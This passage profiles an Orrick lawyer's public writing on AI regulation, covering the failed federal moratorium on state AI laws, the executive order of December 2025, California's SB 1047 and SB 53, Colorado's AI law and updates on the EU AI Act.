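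Orrick explained that states that kept enforcing AI safety laws during the pause would have lost access to $500 million in federal funds for AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposed the proposal, warned that the wording could put the whole $42.45 billion broadband program at risk. The pause had exceptions for general laws that also covered AI, so a state could have kept applying much of its ordinary consumer protection law while its AI-specific statutes went unenforced.

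The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Orrick told companies that state laws remained enforceable "at least for the time being" and that Congress could try again. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and in late October 2026 Software Engineering Daily still described the US as having no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act. It would therefore have been a mistake for a company to stop preparing for state laws in the summer of 2025.

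### Views on regulation

Yavorsky has said less in public about what AI law should look like. Her clearest general comment comes from the San Francisco panel, held while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he vetoed in September 2024. According to Orrick's *The Future of AI Regulation and Legislation*, she said that the EU, the United States and China were taking different approaches but shared some themes: transparency, accountability, safety, ethics and the protection of human rights.

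This is true at a high level but of limited help to a company. Transparency under SB 53 means a large developer publishing how it manages catastrophic risks. Under Colorado's original law, it meant telling a loan applicant that software had contributed to a refusal. A company could do one perfectly and make no progress on the other. China and the EU also have very different ideas of what protecting human rights involves.

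Much of the writing about the EU AI Act on her JD Supra list answers questions about scope and timing. Orrick's monthly updates from 2025 cover which companies fall under the rules for general-purpose AI, how the law treats businesses further down the supply chain, and whether the EU had postponed its deadlines. The question about deadlines arose because the European Commission proposed changes on November 19, 2025, including a delay to the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Another article covers an Italian AI law that took effect in October 2025, so even a company that deals only with the EU may have national rules to check.

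Yavorsky speaks as an adviser to those companies, mostly about their legal exposure. The alert on the federal pause covers which state laws a company might no longer have to follow, without arguing for or against the pause. The Colorado alert reports the governor's concerns about the law but doesn't assess whether its duties would have reduced discrimination or been worth the cost. Her fellow panelist Jeremy Kudon, an Orrick partner who runs legislative campaigns, was more openly political and urged AI companies to help shape state bills.

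This work also has a commercial side. The Colorado alert ends with an invitation to contact its authors with questions, and the panel summary is labeled "Attorney Advertising." Law firms have an incentive to emphasize how complicated the rules are, but Alston & Bird and Bloomberg Government, which is not a law firm, describe them in much the same way. None of her 2025 publications on JD Supra has a title about AI alignment, and the closest any comes to catastrophic risk is the alert on SB 53.
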